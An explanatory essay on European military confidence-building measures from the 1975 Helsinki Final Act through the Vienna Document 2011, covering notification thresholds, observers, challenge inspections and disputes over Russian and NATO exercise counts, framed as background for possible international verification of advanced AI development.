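# Politically binding military inspection in Europe: the Stockholm and Vienna Documents, and whether AI monitoring could take the same form

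## From voluntary notice to mandatory inspection, 1975 to 2011

The Stockholm Document of 1986 and the Vienna Documents that succeeded it are agreements on military openness among the governments of Europe, the United States, Canada and, since 1992, the Central Asian republics. Together they require each state to announce its larger exercises weeks ahead, report on its armed forces every year, and admit foreign inspectors at short notice to an area that the inspecting state chooses. The latest version is the *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 participating States.

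The Stockholm and Vienna Documents are politically binding, which means that governments accept them as obligations to be kept, but not as obligations under international law, as they would a treaty. Many treaties take effect only after ratification, in which a state formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. The Stockholm and Vienna Documents need no ratification, and the Stockholm Document took effect on 1 January 1987, a little over three months after the negotiators finished it. They are an unusual case of states opening their territory to foreign military inspectors without a ratified treaty, which is the reason to ask whether states could agree to check each other's development of the most capable AI systems in the same way.

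### The fear of surprise attack

From the late 1940s NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, faced the Soviet Union and its allies across a line through Germany. The Soviet bloc, which formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955, had the larger conventional forces. Both sides held big manoeuvres, and from outside, the first days of a big manoeuvre look much like the first days of an invasion, as troops leave their barracks, tanks move up and supplies follow. A commander watching from across the border could mistake an attack in preparation for an exercise. He could also mistake a harmless exercise for an attack, and a hasty response might start a war that nobody had planned.

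Confidence-building measures deal with this problem of reading intentions. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, distinguishes "structural" arms control, which limits the number of soldiers and weapons, from "operational" arms control, which is meant to make armies' activities easier to predict without changing those numbers. Advance notice of an exercise is operational.

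Early attempts failed. In 1955 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an "open skies" agreement, under which the two sides would exchange military data and confirm it through unrestricted reconnaissance flights and observers on the ground at key places. The Soviet Union denounced the proposal as an attempt to legitimize espionage. A conference on surprise attack met in Geneva in 1958, but according to Lachowski, the proposals of those years failed because of distrust and a decades-long difference in approach, with Soviet diplomats preferring broad political declarations and Western diplomats wanting technical military measures.

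### The Helsinki measures of 1975

The forum that eventually produced an agreement grew out of a Soviet idea. According to the historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed an all-European security treaty in 1954, with the United States only as an observer. NATO governments insisted on conditions, including full membership for the United States and Canada and a place for human rights on the agenda. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), renamed the OSCE in 1995, opened in Helsinki in July 1973. On 1 August 1975 its 35 participating States, which were the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania, signed the *Helsinki Final Act*. All its provisions on security, economic co-operation and humanitarian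 questions were political commitments.

Only a few pages of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act dealt with military matters. The two alliances held separate talks on troop reductions in Central Europe, which excluded the neutral and non-aligned countries. According to Darilek (1998), those countries championed the first confidence-building measures because they resented this exclusion and wanted more from the CSCE than declarations of principle. Darilek judges that the superpowers did not genuinely welcome the measures.

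The central measure was notice of manoeuvres. A state planning a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops was to notify all the others at least 21 days before it started, or at the earliest opportunity if the manoeuvre was arranged at shorter notice. The notice was to give the manoeuvre's purpose, the states involved, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the expected dates. Notice was optional for smaller manoeuvres and for major troop movements outside manoeuvres.

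The Final Act gave states no right to inspect. The host state decided whether to invite observers, whom to invite, how many could come and on what conditions.

A geographic limit weakened the measures further. States whose territory extended beyond Europe, namely the Soviet Union and Turkey, were expected to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of their frontiers with other European participating States, which left most of European Russia uncovered. At Soviet insistence, the text also put notification on "a voluntary basis". Lachowski finds this odd, since the whole Final Act was already voluntary in the legal sense, and calls it "double voluntariness".

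States applied the measures poorly over the next ten years. In spring 1981, with Poland in political crisis, four Warsaw Pact armies held an exercise called Soyuz-81 on Polish territory without notifying it, on the ground that it involved fewer than 25,000 troops. The Final Act gave other governments no means of checking the figure. That autumn the Soviet Union announced a manoeuvre but left out its name and its size, apparently about 100,000 troops, and gave as its location an area roughly as large as Poland. Warsaw Pact states also rarely invited observers from NATO countries. Lachowski concedes that their conduct was "formally correct", which reflects worse on the measures than on the states, since a government could follow the wording and still tell its neighbours very little. He adds that the procedures could even be used for intimidation, because announcing a large exercise next door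 to Poland was a way to pressure it.

Some assessments were more positive. A US government paper now in the Ford Library called the notice and observer provisions "modest but significant", and Rotfeld, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought their significance more political and psychological than military. Signatories of the Final Act had also agreed that experience with the measures could lead to larger ones, and had provided for follow-up meetings to debate this, which turned out to matter more than the 21 days' notice.

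### The Madrid mandate and the Stockholm conference

The second follow-up meeting was held in Madrid from November 1980 to September 1983, in the aftermath of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and through the imposition of martial law in Poland. The participating states still agreed to call a new conference, and the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting* (1983) set four criteria for any measures the conference adopted.

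The mandate required the measures to be militarily significant and politically binding, which ended the "voluntary basis". They also had to come with "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content", so that states would no longer have to take each other's figures on trust, and to cover the whole of Europe. The mandate does not mention the Ural Mountains, but governments understood the phrase to reach that far. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had accepted the extension in February 1981, in response to a French proposal of 1978. Measures that met these requirements were given a new name, confidence- and security-building measures, or CSBMs.

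The limits of "the whole of Europe" suited particular states. The zone of application excluded Siberia and the territory of the United States and Canada, although both North American countries took part. Activities at sea counted only when they affected security in Europe and formed part of activities within Europe, so an independent naval exercise in the Atlantic was not covered. The Soviet Union later pressed for proper coverage of navies, but according to Lachowski, NATO and the United States blocked it each time.

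The conference opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984 with the same 35 states. A week later the 16 NATO members proposed six measures, including on-site inspection. According to the State Department, delegations then spent most of the next eighteen months arguing over whether the conference should produce declarations, as the Soviet Union and its allies wanted, or concrete steps, as NATO wanted. Working groups formed at the end of 1985, but a substantive result seemed achievable only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspection. The mandate required the conference to end on 19 September. The text was still unfinished that evening, so the delegates agreed to stop the clock, and they adopted the document on 22 September under the earlier date. The text begins with a long reaffirmation of the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force, which gave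 the Eastern side part of what it wanted, but the measures that follow are much closer to the NATO package.

Beside the Final Act, the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference, 1986* (1986) is stricter on each point where the earlier measures had been weak:

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks |
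| Observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitation to all participating States, generally from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On the ground, from the air or both; no right of refusal within a yearly quota |
| Reach into Soviet territory | 250 km from the European frontier | To the Urals |
| Status | Political commitment, on "a voluntary basis" | Politically binding |

According to Rotfeld, the "controlling theme" of the Stockholm decisions was the wish to make all the participating States more confident that a surprise attack in Europe was impossible. A government could still mass an army, but the new measures made it harder to pass this off as an exercise, because an undeclared concentration of troops was now itself a breach and another state could send inspectors.

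### The Vienna Documents

Talks on further CSBMs opened in Vienna in March 1989 and led to five versions of a new document over the next 22 years.

- **1990** (adopted 17 November): a yearly exchange of information on forces, weapon deployments and military budgets, and a procedure for questioning unusual military activity.
- **1992** (4 March): a zone of application that takes in Central Asia and the Caucasus, with lower thresholds for notice and observation and tighter limits on large exercises.
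- **1994** (28 November): a yearly exchange on defence planning, and a programme of military contacts.
- **1999** (16 November): a chapter encouraging neighbouring states to agree extra measures suited to their own region.
- **2011** (30 November): a commitment to reissue the document at least every five years, with amendments normally taking effect on the day of their adoption.

Each version incorporated the one before. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1994* (1994), for example, "integrates a set of new confidence- and security-building measures with measures previously adopted", so a government needs only the latest text to know its duties. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) made the largest single addition. The Stockholm Document had dealt mainly with military exercises, but from 1990 states also had to describe the armies themselves, down to the peacetime location, authorised strength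 and heavy weapons of each brigade or regiment. Lachowski notes, however, that negotiators in that round failed to agree on stricter limits for exercises than those of 1986.

After the Soviet Union broke up, ten former Soviet republics joined the CSCE on 30 January 1992. Each government had agreed, in a letter dated the day before, to apply all the provisions of the Vienna Document. The same year, the participating States created the Forum for Security Co-operation in Vienna, which has negotiated and amended CSBMs by consensus ever since.

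Consensus became harder to reach. Lachowski thought the 1999 version showed a process that had "lost momentum", and the next version took twelve years, as the OSCE (2011) acknowledged when announcing it. Many of the 2011 changes were small, such as more accurate co-ordinates for military units and a request that inspectors take account of the host's public holidays. The thresholds for notifying exercises stayed at their 1992 levels, although European armies had shrunk a great deal since then. The OSCE's article *Vienna Document 2011* presented the five-yearly reissue as the start of a fuller modernization. As of March 2026, the 2011 text was still the latest version.

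Three treaties from the same years serve as comparisons because they made similar checks legally binding. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, under on-site inspection. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. According to the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*, 23 states negotiated it in parallel with the talks on the first Vienna Document. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed on 24 March 1992, revived Eisenhower's proposal by letting its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

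## What states must tell each other about exercises and forces

Under the Vienna Document, each participating State sends all the others a calendar of its larger exercises for the following year by 15 November every year, and a description of its armed forces by 15 December. It must also give written notice of each exercise on the calendar at least 42 days before it starts, and invite foreign observers to the largest ones. The requirements for the calendar, the notice and the invitation come from the Stockholm Document.

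### The calendar and the 42-day notice

In the Stockholm text published by the U.S. Department of State, each calendar entry is only an outline, giving the exercise's purpose, area, expected number of troops, level of command and the 14-day window in which it is expected to start. Governments may correct an entry until they send the 42-day notice. They may also hold exercises that were not on the calendar, though these "should be as few as possible".

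The notice divides the exercise into phases, from the first transfers of troops to the recovery at the end, and gives dates, map co-ordinates and a tactical purpose for each. It also lists each country's troops, the divisions taking part, the tanks, artillery and helicopters, and the number of aircraft sorties. A neighbour with satellites can compare this plan with what the troops do, and will see if a tank division drives towards the border when it should be going home.

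The state hosting an exercise must send the notice, even if none of its own soldiers take part. In the 1980s, West Germany therefore had to announce large American exercises on its soil. Troops moving into Europe from outside the zone of application also count, so the rules covered American reinforcements crossing the Atlantic.

The Stockholm thresholds for notification apply to land forces "in the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command", if they form a division or at least two brigades or regiments. Most later disputes are about what belongs under that single command. Amphibious landings and parachute drops have a lower threshold of 3,000 troops, presumably because a small force can begin an invasion that way.

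### Observers

The host sends its invitation together with the notice, and the other governments have 21 days to reply. Under the 1986 rules, each government may send two observers. The host briefs them daily, gives them a map, shows them the main combat units and, where possible, lets them talk to commanders and troops. The observers may use their own binoculars once the host has examined them.

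The stated purpose of observation is to let observers confirm that the activity is "non-threatening in character". Observers follow the host's programme and have no right to see restricted sites, whereas inspectors choose the area they visit. But the observers' visit lasts for as long as the number of troops stays above the observation threshold, which is long enough to see if the exercise is nothing like the one described in the host's notification.

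### The yearly description of forces

In the first weeks of the Stockholm conference, NATO proposed that states exchange information on the organisation and location of their forces, but the 1986 document did not include such an exchange. Since 1990, the exchange has provided a baseline for the other measures. A notice that mentions two brigades is more useful to a foreign officer who already knows where they are based and how many tanks they have, and who can visit a declared unit to check.

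The 2011 Vienna Document has one chapter on military organisation, manpower and major weapons, and another on defence planning, according to Shakirov's *The Future of the Vienna Document* (2019), a paper for a Russian research centre. The OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace* still describes the information exchange as a duty of all 57 states, although Russia has since stopped supplying its data.

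Between 1986 and 2011 governments also lowered most of the thresholds and added new ones:

| | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, 42 days ahead | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Notice of landings and parachute drops | 3,000 troops | 3,000 troops |
| Invitation to observers | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
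| Observers at landings and parachute drops | 5,000 troops | 3,500 troops |
| Largest exercises | Above 75,000 troops only with early announcement | One above 40,000 troops in three years |
| Description of forces | None | Yearly, by 15 December |

An exercise has to reach only one of these figures to trigger the obligation. The 1986 rule on observers counted only troops, so a state could hold an exercise with 16,000 soldiers and 400 tanks without inviting foreign observers. Under the OSCE's 2011 text, the tanks alone would require an invitation. The thresholds for notice and for observers are the same for armoured vehicles and artillery, so an exercise with 250 guns requires both, however few soldiers take part.

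### Limits on the largest exercises

Under the Stockholm Document, a state could not hold a notifiable exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the exercise was in the calendar by 15 November of the year before. Other governments could therefore have less than two months' warning of a 50,000-troop exercise in early January. If an exercise involved more than 75,000 troops, the state had to announce it by 15 November two calendar years before. This gave other governments between about thirteen months' warning, for an exercise in January, and about twenty-five, for one in December, though people usually describe it as two years' warning.

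The limits restricted only how quickly a government could arrange a very large exercise, not how large an exercise could be or how many a state could hold.

The 2011 rules limit large exercises. According to Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, a chapter on the events of 2014, in three calendar years a state may hold only one activity with more than 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armoured combat vehicles or 900 heavy artillery pieces. Smaller activities are limited to three or six a year, depending on their size. Anthony thinks there may be a strong case for revisiting these limits.

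### An exercise of 14,000 troops

Suppose that a state plans an exercise of 14,000 troops in two brigades, under one commander, starting on 1 September.

The Stockholm Document requires the state to give notice of the exercise because it includes the required two brigades and its 14,000 troops exceed the 13,000 threshold. The state enters the exercise in its calendar by 15 November of the previous year and notifies the other 34 governments by 21 July. It does not have to invite observers, because that requirement starts at 17,000 troops. The other governments know when and where the exercise will take place, but their officers will not see it unless one of those governments requests an inspection.

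Under the Vienna Document 2011 the two dates are the same. But the exercise is now well over the notice threshold and 1,000 troops over the threshold for observers, so the state must also invite observers from all 56 other participating States. The exercise counts towards the state's yearly limit too.

Small changes to the plan can greatly reduce what the state must tell others, or delay when it must tell them. With 12,900 troops and few tanks, the exercise falls outside the 1986 rules, while the 2011 rules require a notice but no observers. If the planners split it into two exercises of 7,000 troops, each with its own commander, neither document requires a notice. If the defence ministry keeps the plan from the two brigades until the morning of 1 September, it doesn't have to notify other states until that morning.

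### Exercises begun without warning

This last exemption was introduced at the same time as the 42-day rule. Armies test their readiness by sounding an alert, and an alert announced to foreign governments six weeks ahead would be a poor test. Both documents therefore allow a state to give notice of such an exercise when it begins. The state need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

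The exemption from prior notification requires only that the troops had no advance notice of the exercise. A general staff can prepare the alert for months, and other governments have no practical way of finding out when the soldiers learned of it. The exemption may also extend to the limits on size. The Stockholm Document applies those limits to activities "subject to prior notification" and treats no-notice exercises as exceptions to prior notification, so a government could argue that it may call out 80,000 troops on alert without having announced the exercise long before.

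Russia began holding large no-notice exercises regularly in early 2013. Anthony counts six that year, starting in February with the largest of its kind in two decades, and five in 2014. The July 2013 exercise was larger still, with some 160,000 troops and about 1,000 tanks and other armoured vehicles (The Moscow Times, 2014), but it took place mainly in the Far East, outside the zone of application. NATO (2017) cites a statement by Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, that Russia had held 24 large no-notice exercises and many smaller ones by November 2017.

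Russian officials were open about their legal basis for giving no advance notice of sudden exercises. Sergei Ryzhkov, the head of the defence ministry's treaty implementation department, told journalists that Russia may notify other countries of such exercises "only when the exercises begin", according to Hill Post. NATO's deputy secretary general, Alexander Vershbow, accepted that reading, and in AP's *NATO* report called the exemption a loophole. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, was harsher, calling the drills "a way to not implement the agreements", as quoted by International Business Times. Russia replied that the agreements did not apply to the drills.

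On 26 February 2014 Russia put forces in its Western and Central Military Districts on alert in an exercise that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said had nothing to do with the unrest in Ukraine. Anthony writes that the exercise appears to have positioned forces that later took part in the operation in Crimea, and to have provided a "smokescreen" for moving special and airborne forces there. The rules were meant to prevent states from using exercises as cover in this way, but the exemption for alerts helped make it possible.

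The second began on 16 March 2015, when Russia announced a no-notice exercise with 38,000 personnel. By 21 March, according to the NATO StratCom COE, Russia's combined exercises had grown to 80,000 personnel. They had also run well past 72 hours, so Russia had to invite observers if all these forces belonged to one activity under one command. Opinions differed on whether Russia had broken the rules. Norway, which borders Russia, concluded that it had not and made no complaint at the OSCE.

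### Counting to stay under a threshold

Each September the Russian armed forces finish their training year with a large exercise in one of their military districts. The names rotate: Zapad is Russian for west, Vostok for east, Tsentr for centre and Kavkaz for the Caucasus. NATO has compared the numbers that the Russian defence ministry announced with outside estimates:

| Exercise | Military district | Troops announced | Troops estimated |
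|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad-2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok-2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr-2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz-2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad-2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

NATO is a party to the dispute and does not explain how its analysts reached their estimates, but the announced figures are suspicious even without them. Russia announced about 100,000 troops for exercises in the Eastern and Central districts, which lie wholly or mostly beyond the Urals. For exercises inside the zone of application, it announced around 12,000, just below the 13,000 at which observers become compulsory. NATO concludes that Russia splits its European exercises into parts small enough to avoid the rules. The pattern is clear only from 2013. For Tsentr-2011, NATO gives 12,000 as both the announced and the estimated number.

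Zapad-2017, which Russia held with Belarus, is the best-known case. *Zapad-2017* (2017), from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the "rather obsessive attention to numbers" to the threshold for observers. The totals the two governments announced were all below it: 12,700 troops against 13,000, about 250 tanks against 300, and 200 rocket and artillery systems against 250. The troop total was still well above the 9,000 that requires notice, but Russia counted only the troops on its own territory, supposedly about 2,500, and declined to give notice of that part.

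NATO reported estimates of about 12,000 troops in Belarus, fairly close to the 10,200 that the two governments had declared there. Almost all of the discrepancy was therefore on the Russian side of the border, where the estimates imply some 50,000 troops or more. NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, argued that the simultaneous activities across Russia "together constituted a single strategic exercise". General Salyukov, the commander of the Russian army, later gave this argument some support by telling the news agency TASS that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise".

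Russia counted differently for Zapad-2021. *The Zapad-2021 exercises. Russian strategy in practice* (2021), by the Polish research centre OSW, reports that the defence ministry itself announced up to 200,000 participants, of whom 12,800 were to train in Belarus, again just below 13,000. A Russian general then told foreign diplomats that no more than 6,400 of the participants came under the Vienna Document, too few to require even a notice. The Moscow Times' *Russia, Belarus Launch Massive Zapad-2021 Military Drills as NATO Watches* (2021) reported that NATO had not been invited to send observers.

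The gap between 200,000 and 6,400 depends on what is being counted. OSW understood the general to mean that none of the 15 training grounds would have more than 6,400 soldiers, and calculated that this still allowed 96,000 in total. It also suggested that the real force was at least twice the announced 200,000, but it based this on thin evidence, the large share of engineers, signallers and other specialists. The stronger objection relies on a Russian figure. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* cites Gerasimov as saying that 20,000 troops took part at the Mulino training area alone on 13 September 2021. If that is right, a single site exceeded the threshold for observers.

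Russia used the same argument on 26 January 2022, four weeks before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its delegation told the Forum for Security Co-operation that an exercise with Belarus did "not exceed the threshold subject to notification". The British diplomat Narayan quoted this assurance to the Forum in February 2026, in *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*.

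### Forces outside the categories

The difference between announced and estimated numbers may not be entirely due to dishonesty, because the thresholds count only land forces and amphibious, airmobile and airborne troops. Under the Stockholm Document, a state must include aircraft in its notice only if a notifiable land exercise will involve at least 200 sorties, so it can hold a separate air exercise of any size without telling anyone. Independent naval exercises are also exempt.

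Russia's strategic exercises include many such people. OSW lists the National Guard, interior ministry troops, border guards, and local administrations and companies with defence tasks. By Estonia's count, Zapad-2021 also had 65 warships and 250 aircraft. An outside estimate that includes sailors, air crews and guardsmen will be higher than an honest count of soldiers under one land command. But the gap between 60,000 and 12,700 would be hard to explain this way. The 20,000 at Mulino are a different problem because that figure covers a single training area.

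Shakirov recommends that Russia seek three things the rules leave out: information on forces that rotate through other countries, naval measures, and inspections of American missile defence bases in Europe. Shakirov also records that in 2012 the participating States modestly improved the rules by adopting, on a Russian initiative, a decision on prior notice of major military activities below the thresholds.

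### Russia's reply and its complaints about NATO

Russia maintains that it has followed the rules as written. Shakirov agrees that the no-notice exercises and those just below 13,000 troops complied with Russia's formal commitments, but notes the Western view that they violate the spirit, if not the letter, of the document. He also reports NATO officials' complaint that Russia has not held an exercise above the observer threshold since 1991. He advises Moscow to hold one, with full observation, as a gesture.

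NATO (2015) answered that it announces all its own exercises months in advance and opens them to observers, including Russians. That is a real difference in conduct, although NATO was also moving towards exercises at shorter notice. Anthony notes that in September 2014 NATO promised a new rapid-reaction force that it would test in short-notice exercises.

Russian diplomats have since used NATO's argument about Zapad-2017 against NATO. Zhdanova (2025), in *NATO’s provocative military activities*, told the Forum in May 2025 that the alliance holds some fifty activities a year near Russia's borders, with more than 300,000 troops. She dismissed NATO's briefings on them as closer to intimidation than to reassurance. In September her deputy, Bushuev (2025), in *Russia’s military transparency and NATO countries’ provocative military activities*, complained that NATO was running several exercises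 at once, including Quadriga 2025, Iron Defender 2025 and Namejs 2025, with "a single underlying operational concept". By his count they involved some 60,000 troops from 18 NATO countries and Australia.

Bushuev's most specific charge is that Poland reported around 8,000 troops for Iron Defender to the OSCE, while a Polish deputy defence minister had put the number at around 30,000 in an interview. The reported figure is below the threshold for a notice. If both figures are correct, the gap resembles the ones that NATO found in Russian announcements. It may also have the same innocent explanation, that the higher figure covers everybody involved and the lower only the land forces that count towards the threshold. Bushuev did not say which forces either figure included.

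Bushuev's comparison with Russia's own exercise is weaker. Russia and Belarus had reduced Zapad-2025 and moved its Belarusian part away from the border. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* (2025) reports that Belarus still planned to invite observers, although troop numbers were now below the notification threshold. According to Bushuev, officials from 23 countries came, including the United States, Hungary and Türkiye, but most NATO members stayed away. He called the NATO exercises almost ten times as large, which would mean Zapad-2025 had little more than 6,000 troops. Kyiv Post (2025) reported that Lithuanian intelligence had estimated 30,000 in all, including 6,000 to 8,000 in Belarus. Bushuev seems to have counted all the linked NATO exercises but only the smallest part of Russia's.

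Each side therefore counts the other's exercises together but its own separately, and the Vienna Document gives no outside body the power to decide which exercises belong together. Changing the definition would require consensus. Western governments sought a stronger text at a special meeting of the Forum on 9 November 2016, but Russia would not agree. According to Shakirov, Russia held that the rules should change only as part of a wider settlement that included an end to NATO's policy of military deterrence.

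## How inspections and evaluation visits work

The Vienna Document gives each government the right to go and look when governments disagree about the size of an exercise, but it appoints no one to settle the disagreement. In an inspection, a government sends a small team to an area it chooses, usually because troops are or may be training there. In an evaluation visit, it sends an even smaller team to a particular military unit to compare the soldiers and weapons there with the figures in the host's yearly description of its forces. The Stockholm Document introduced inspections, and the Vienna Document 1990 added evaluation visits.

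### From the request to the report

Under the Stockholm Document, a request for an inspection must state the map co-ordinates of the area, the team's preferred point of entry, its starting point, and whether it will work on the ground, from the air or both. The area can be as large as an army (a formation of several divisions) needs for manoeuvres. It must be terrain where notifiable activities take place, or where another state believes one is under way.

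The receiving state has 24 hours to reply. Within 36 hours of the request, it must let the team into the country at an entry point as close to the area as possible. The inspection may last 48 hours, counted from the team's arrival in the area. The receiving state must get the team there "without delay", but has no fixed deadline. A slow journey from the border would therefore not shorten the inspection, but it would give the troops more time to prepare.

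If a government sends its request at noon on a Monday, the other government must answer by noon on Tuesday, and the team can enter the country by midnight that day. If the inspectors reach the area at six on Wednesday morning, they must finish by six on Friday morning, 90 hours after the request.

A Soviet inspection of a NATO winter exercise in northern Norway in March 1988 followed roughly this timetable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), Norway learned of the demand on a Friday night, and the inspectors were due to fly in from Leningrad on Sunday morning. The exercise had 14,000 troops, too few to make observers compulsory, so an inspection may have been the Soviet government's only way to insist on seeing it.

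A team has at most four inspectors, who may divide into two groups. They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and since 1990 they have also been allowed to bring video cameras and passive night-vision devices. The host provides cross-country vehicles, meals and beds, but inspectors may use their own tents and rations. Within the 48 hours, the team can return to any part of the area as often as it likes.

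For an aerial inspection, the two governments agree on an aircraft that gives the team a continuous view of the ground. The inspectors choose the route, speed and altitude, and pass their instructions to the crew through an official of the host state. They may leave the filed flight plan for a closer look at something if air safety and the rules on restricted places permit. One inspector may check the navigation instruments and charts at any time, which makes it hard for the host to fly the team over the wrong place.

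Afterwards the inspecting state writes a report and sends a copy to every participating state. The other governments have already seen the request and the reply, so they know if the host was unhelpful from the start. No committee or court reviews the report, so each government draws its own conclusions, and any state may ask another for clarification.

### The rule against delay

Paragraph 66 of the Stockholm Document allowed a state to request an inspection where another state's compliance was "in doubt", and paragraph 70 required it to give its reasons. Under these two rules alone, a reluctant host could have called the doubts unfounded, asked for evidence and prolonged the discussion until the troops were back in barracks.

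Paragraph 72 prevented this by stating that a dispute about whether the reasons were valid "will not prevent or delay the conduct of an inspection". Paragraph 71 also required the host to "reply in the affirmative", subject only to the yearly quotas. The host could object to the reasons, but the 24-hour and 36-hour time limits still applied. In practice, the inspecting state alone decided whether its doubts justified a visit.

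The text set no standard for the reasons either, so a government could use a satellite picture to choose the area and then give a reason vague enough to keep the picture secret. Governments often learn of troop movements from satellites and other intelligence sources that they prefer not to discuss. The participating States recognised that such "national technical means" could play a role in monitoring compliance.

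The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* correctly described the new inspections as "automatic" and reported that a state with intelligence about an unannounced concentration of troops could demand a flight over the area. It also reported that the host would have to supply an aircraft within 12 hours, but the adopted document contains no such deadline. The document leaves the choice of aircraft to mutual agreement and has no procedure for resolving a disagreement. A host could therefore probably delay a flight by disputing the choice of aircraft, though it would still have to let the team inspect on the ground.

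### How the reasons disappeared

Governments no longer have to state doubts or reasons. The change came between the second and third Vienna Documents:

| Version | Compliance must be in doubt | Reasons must be given | Dispute over reasons cannot cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Yes (para. 66) | Yes (para. 70) | Yes (para. 72) |
| Vienna Document 1990 | Yes (para. 78) | Yes (para. 82) | Yes (para. 84) |
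| Vienna Document 1992 | Yes (para. 78) | Yes (para. 82) | Yes (para. 84) |
| Vienna Document 1994 | No (para. 73) | No | No longer needed |
| Vienna Document 2011 | No (para. 75) | No | No longer needed |

The Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992 repeat the three Stockholm rules almost word for word. Paragraph 73 of the Vienna Document 1994 simply allows any participating State to send an inspection request to any other within the zone. The request no longer has to give reasons, so the list of what it must contain now begins with the location. The rule against delay was also dropped, since without reasons there is nothing to dispute. Paragraph 75 of the Vienna Document 2011 keeps the shorter wording.

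The right to inspect hardly changed, since in 1993 a state could already inspect whatever the host thought of its reasons. But the requesting government had to declare that it doubted the host's compliance, and every other participating State was informed. Many governments would hesitate to declare such doubt over an ordinary exercise in a friendly country. After 1994 they could request inspections routinely.

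A small part of the old condition remains in the definition of the area. If the area isn't known to be used for notifiable activities, some state must believe that such an activity is taking place there. That state does not have to explain its belief, and the 1994 text gives the host no right to contest it.

People still call Vienna Document inspections "challenge" inspections. They fit the specialist meaning of the term, which is a check at short notice in a place the inspecting state chooses, whereas a routine inspection goes to a site on an agreed list. A host must accept them until its quota is filled. The word also suggests an accusation, which was accurate under the Stockholm rules but has not been since 1994.

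### What the host may keep closed

Inside the area, the inspectors have a right of "access, entry and unobstructed survey", with many exceptions. They may not enter sensitive points or areas that are normally closed to outsiders, nor any military or other defence installations, ships, military vehicles or aircraft. They can still count passing tanks from the roadside or look at a barracks from a helicopter.

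Exceptions this broad could have made the right to inspect worthless, since a general staff might declare a whole training ground sensitive. The Stockholm negotiators therefore agreed that restricted areas should be as few and as small as possible. A host may not restrict ground where notifiable activities can take place, except for particular military installations, which must also be small. It also may not use restricted areas to prevent an inspection of notifiable activities.

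These limits are sensible, but the host decides where they apply. If an escort officer stops the team at a wood and calls it a sensitive point, the inspectors have no one to appeal to during their 48 hours. They can describe the incident in their report, and other governments can then ask the host what was in the wood.

Escorts from the receiving state stay with the inspectors throughout, on foot and in vehicles and aircraft. This protects the host's secrets and lets the host know exactly what the team has seen. The inspectors have the privileges and immunities of diplomats under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, so the host cannot arrest them as spies. The negotiators could use this existing legal status even though their own document was not a treaty.

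The 1990 version added some practical protections. The host must make sure the troops in the area know who the inspectors are and that its people do nothing to endanger them. The inspectors must take account of the host's safety concerns. They also gained the right to ask for briefings, including from commanders of units in the area. A briefing may explain why the troops are there, which the inspectors could not learn by counting vehicles.

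The host pays the costs of the inspection, unless the inspecting state uses its own aircraft or vehicles. The inspecting state pays for travel to and from the point of entry. A small country can therefore afford to inspect a large one.

### Three visits, 144 hours

No state has to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. Three inspections of 48 hours each take six days in total, so for the other 98 per cent of the year no foreign inspector is at work in the country under these rules. If every team splits into two groups of one to three people for its whole stay, the groups' combined inspection time rises from 144 hours to 288.

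The figure is 144 hours for both Russia and Luxembourg, although the European part of Russia alone is about 1,500 times as large as Luxembourg. Three teams could see nearly everything of military interest in Luxembourg, but in Russia they would see only three areas, each no bigger than an army needs for its manoeuvres. Equal quotas reflect the sovereign equality of states, but they suit large countries much better than small ones.

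Three inspections are valuable for the uncertainty they create beforehand, though they could never show that a country as big as Russia has no undeclared exercises. A general who plans to hide 20,000 troops in a forest cannot know whether a satellite will spot them, or whether a foreign government will then ask to inspect that forest. Three well-chosen visits may be enough to create this uncertainty, provided that the host's quota has not already been used up.

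States compete for these visits more than the rule of one per state suggests. In 1986, the 28 of 35 participating States outside the Warsaw Pact had to share three possible inspections a year on Soviet territory. There are now 57 participating States, so 56 governments share three visits a year to Russia. A state faces no overall limit on how many inspections it carries out, and could in principle visit each of the other 56 once a year.

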